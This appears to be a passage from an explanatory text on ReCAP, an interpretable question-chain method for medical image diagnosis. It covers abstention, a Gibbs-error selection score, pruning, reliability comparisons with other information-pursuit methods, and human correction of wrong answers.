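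When answers come from radiology reports, "unknown" means that the report doesn't give the answer. That omission can itself be evidence if radiologists tend to leave out what is normal. In ReCAP (*Reliable Concept Acquisition with Pruning*), the answering model instead refuses a question when it is too uncertain about the image. The classifier network treats a refused question as if it had never been asked, so it can't use the refusal as a hint about the diagnosis.

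ReCAP abstains when the dropout uncertainty exceeds a threshold set for each concept. This table shows how much abstaining helps before any questions are selected.

| Dataset | Concepts | Wrong answers without abstention | Wrong answers among those given | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR (retinas) | 4 | 18.3% | 11.0% | 29.6% |
| BrEaST (breast ultrasound) | 7 | 23.3% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| PH2 (skin) | 8 | 20.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% |
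| OAI (knee x-rays) | 10 | 6.8% | 2.4% | 20.2% |
| WBCatt (white blood cells) | 29 | 8.2% | 2.7% | 24.1% |

Abstention removes many errors but leaves between a sixth and two fifths of the questions unanswered. The remaining errors are those the answering model makes with confidence.

### A score that separates diagnoses

ReCAP also replaces information gain. Imagine drawing two patients at random. The score is based on the probability $R$ that both fit the history $S$ and have different diagnoses:

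$$R(S) = p(S)^2\,G(S), \qquad G(S) = 1 - \sum_y p(y \mid S)^2.$$

Here $p(S)$ is the probability that a patient fits the history, and $G(S)$, the *Gibbs error*, is the probability that two patients who fit it have different diagnoses. A good question makes $R$ fall as far as possible. Its expected gain is

$$\Delta(q \mid S) = p(S)^2\Big[G(S) - \sum_a p(a)^3\,G(S, a)\Big],$$

where $a$ runs over yes, no and abstention, $p(a)$ is the probability of that answer given the history, and $G(S,a)$ is the Gibbs error after it. The probability is cubed because the answer must occur and both imagined patients must share it.

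ReCAP computes this with two small networks. One predicts the answer to every remaining question, and the other is a classifier like V-IP's. ReCAP needs no querier or generative model of all the answers. Questioning stops when the Gibbs error falls below a tolerance. With two diagnoses, a tolerance of 0.05 means stopping once one of them reaches a probability of about 97%.

The score is *adaptively submodular*, which means that a question's expected gain never rises as the history gets longer. This is the counterpart, for question chains, of the property that LaBo's score has. Greedy selection with a fixed number of questions is therefore guaranteed to achieve at least the same fraction, $1 - 1/e$, of the average reduction in $R$ that the best strategy could achieve with as many questions. Information gain lacks this guarantee.

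The guarantee requires exact probabilities and an answering model that always gives the same answer to the same question about the same image. If the estimated gains are off by at most $\epsilon$, the bound falls by $2k\epsilon$ after $k$ questions. The guarantee applies to the reduction in $R$, not to accuracy or the length of the chain, and it doesn't cover early stopping or pruning.

### What the score rewards

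The next table applies the formula to some simple questions. There are two equally common diagnoses, no history yet, and no abstention unless stated.

| Question | ReCAP's gain | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Determines the diagnosis | 0.500 | 1 bit |
| Irrelevant; yes, no and abstention equally likely | 0.444 | 0 |
| Yes half the time; points to the right diagnosis 80% of the time | 0.420 | 0.28 bits |
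| One half of an exclusive-or pair, such as "red?" for the tiles | 0.375 | 0 |
| Irrelevant; yes half the time | 0.375 | 0 |
| Finding that proves one diagnosis but occurs in 17.5% of patients | 0.232 | 0.20 bits |

One question from an exclusive-or pair gets the same gain as an irrelevant coin toss, so the score can't be used to identify the pair. Any question that splits the patients evenly scores well, because an even split separates many pairs of patients whatever their diagnoses. Abstentions can raise the score of a useless question by dividing the patients into three groups instead of two.

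The score does help once one question of the pair is in the history. If the classifier knows whether a tile is red, the term in square brackets is 0.5 for "striped?" and still 0.375 for a coin toss. But if the list also contains 298 irrelevant questions whose answers split evenly, ReCAP would take about 100 questions on average to find the first question of the pair, as would information pursuit.

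Nahiduzzaman and colleagues found the same preference in their simulations. Their main test had one exclusive-or pair, three rare findings and three weak signs that were each present in 15% of patients. After two questions, ReCAP was right in 80% of cases and information gain in 70%. When they turned the pair into pure noise, ReCAP still selected the pair first and was 23.5 points behind information gain after two questions. It also fell behind when the weak signs were each present in half of the patients.

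The preference for even splits also makes the guarantee less useful. After three irrelevant coin tosses, $p(S)$ is 1/8 and $R$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.008. That is more than 98% of the largest possible reduction, although the tosses give no information about the diagnosis. On the knee data, ReCAP reached at least 98.9% of the best possible reduction, but this is only weak evidence that its questions were useful for diagnosis.

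*Pruning* removes some of the useless questions after questioning has stopped. ReCAP tries deleting the answers one by one. It drops an answer if the diagnosis stays the same and the class probabilities change by no more than a small total amount (0.05 on most datasets). On the knee x-rays, this shortened the average explanation from 5.4 answers to 2.9 without changing any diagnosis.

A question that is uninformative about the class is easy to prune because its answer has no effect on the posterior. Pruning the question also removes any false answer to it, which makes the explanation more reliable without improving the answering model. The deleted answers did influence which questions came next, so the pruned list supports the prediction but no longer shows how the classifier reached it.

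### How often a right diagnosis rests on a false answer

On average over the five datasets in the abstention table, 27.1% of correct diagnoses from generative information pursuit relied on at least one false answer, compared with 9.6% for ReCAP. ReCAP was also slightly more accurate, at 85.8% against 83.8%.

| Method | Answers in the explanation | Explanations without a false answer | Correct diagnoses resting on a false answer |
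|---|---|---|---|
| V-IP | 7.2 | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| IUAV-IP | 6.0 | 57.8% | 33.0% |
| EUAV-IP | 5.5 | 64.0% | 30.4% |
| Generative information pursuit | 4.7 | 65.4% | 27.1% |
| ReCAP | 2.0 | 84.7% | 9.6% |

Both uncertainty-aware methods were more reliable than V-IP, on which they are based, but less reliable on average than the generative version from 2022, which ignores uncertainty. The shorter a method's explanations were, the more reliable it was, because each additional answer is another chance of an error.

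The share of explanations with a false answer falls from 27.1% to 9.6% with ReCAP, but most of that fall could come from giving fewer answers. Assuming independent errors, a rough calculation gives a false-answer rate of about 6.5% for the explanations with 4.7 answers and 4.9% for ReCAP's. At the 6.5% rate, explanations as short as ReCAP's would contain a false answer only about 13% of the time.

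The quality of the answers also matters. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues compared the methods on the blood cell images after the same number of questions. ReCAP's explanations contained no false answers more than 90% of the time for up to ten questions, while the other methods got worse as more questions were asked.

The comparison with generative information pursuit doesn't isolate the effect of the new score, because that method had no abstention or pruning. Without pruning, ReCAP's average would drop from 84.7% to about 79.5%. The simulations come closer to a fair test of the score, since ReCAP and information gain used the same abstentions and stopped at the same Gibbs error. In the simulations, 91.3% of ReCAP's explanations had no false answers, compared with 89.0% of those chosen by information gain.

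Some of the test sets are also very small, with 40 images for PH2 and about 50 for BrEaST. The paper acknowledges that its measure has a loophole, because a model that always abstains never gives a false answer.

### From human labels to foundation models

The two uncertainty-aware methods and ReCAP all used answering models trained on human labels for 4 to 38 medical concepts. Foundation models supplied the answers in only some of the other experiments. Flan-T5 answered questions about radiology reports and Llama simulated the patient in the medical dialogues, both working from text. Concept-QA, which produced the shark chain, answers questions about images. It was trained using GPT and CLIP, and it never abstains.

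ReCAP might help less with answers like Concept-QA's. Dropout can detect an answer near 50%, but the pseudo-labels can train a network to be confidently wrong, as with the grass behind the tiger. Setting the abstention threshold also requires some human labels, to find the level of uncertainty at which answers become unreliable. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues list natural images and longer concept lists as future work.

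Long chains are a further obstacle. If 13% of Concept-QA's answers were false and the errors were independent, only about one in 1,000 ImageNet chains of 50 answers would contain no false answers. At an error rate of 6%, about one in 20 would. For chains this long, counting the false answers would be more realistic than asking whether there are any.

### Which answers a person should check

A person can correct the model's wrong answers, but checking all of them takes time. According to Nahiduzzaman and colleagues, *interactive concept bottleneck models* choose which concepts a person should check based on how uncertain each one is, how much a correction should improve the prediction, and how much the check costs.

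The choice of which answer to check first should depend on more than how likely each answer is to be wrong. Suppose one answer has a 30% chance of being false, but reversing it would not change the label. Another has a 5% chance of being false, and reversing it would change the label. Someone who wants the right label should check the second answer, while someone who wants a true explanation should start with the first. A program can find which answers would change the label by reversing each one in turn and running the classifier network again, which takes 20 runs for a chain of 20 answers.

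ReCAP's answer-predicting network could also help find wrong answers. It computes how probable each answer is given the earlier ones, so a "yes" to "marine animal" after a "no" to "lives near water" should get a low probability. A program could show such pairs to a person first. When pruning leaves only two answers, a doctor could check both.

A question chain may need to ask more questions after a person corrects a wrong answer. Suppose the answering model sees a photograph of the shark from the four-animal example and wrongly returns "yes" for feathers. The classifier then asks "black?", gets a "no" and settles on the sparrow. If a person corrects the first answer, the trout and the shark become equally likely. The answer to "black?" is true but doesn't distinguish them, so the classifier still has to ask about gill slits. A concept bottleneck would already have scored the gill slits, so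 the same correction would give the right label at once.

After a correction, the classifier can continue from the full corrected history or go back to the corrected question and discard the later questions and answers. Continuing keeps every true answer, while going back gives a shorter explanation and, for the ImageNet shark, would probably remove the questions about snakes.

Corrections can also make the label worse, as Almudévar and colleagues found for ordinary bottlenecks. If the answering model is always wrong about feathers, the classifier network learns to associate a "no" for feathers with birds. When a person corrects the answer for a sparrow to "yes", the network predicts "fish". Including some human answers in the network's training histories would reduce this risk, but it would again require people to label concepts.
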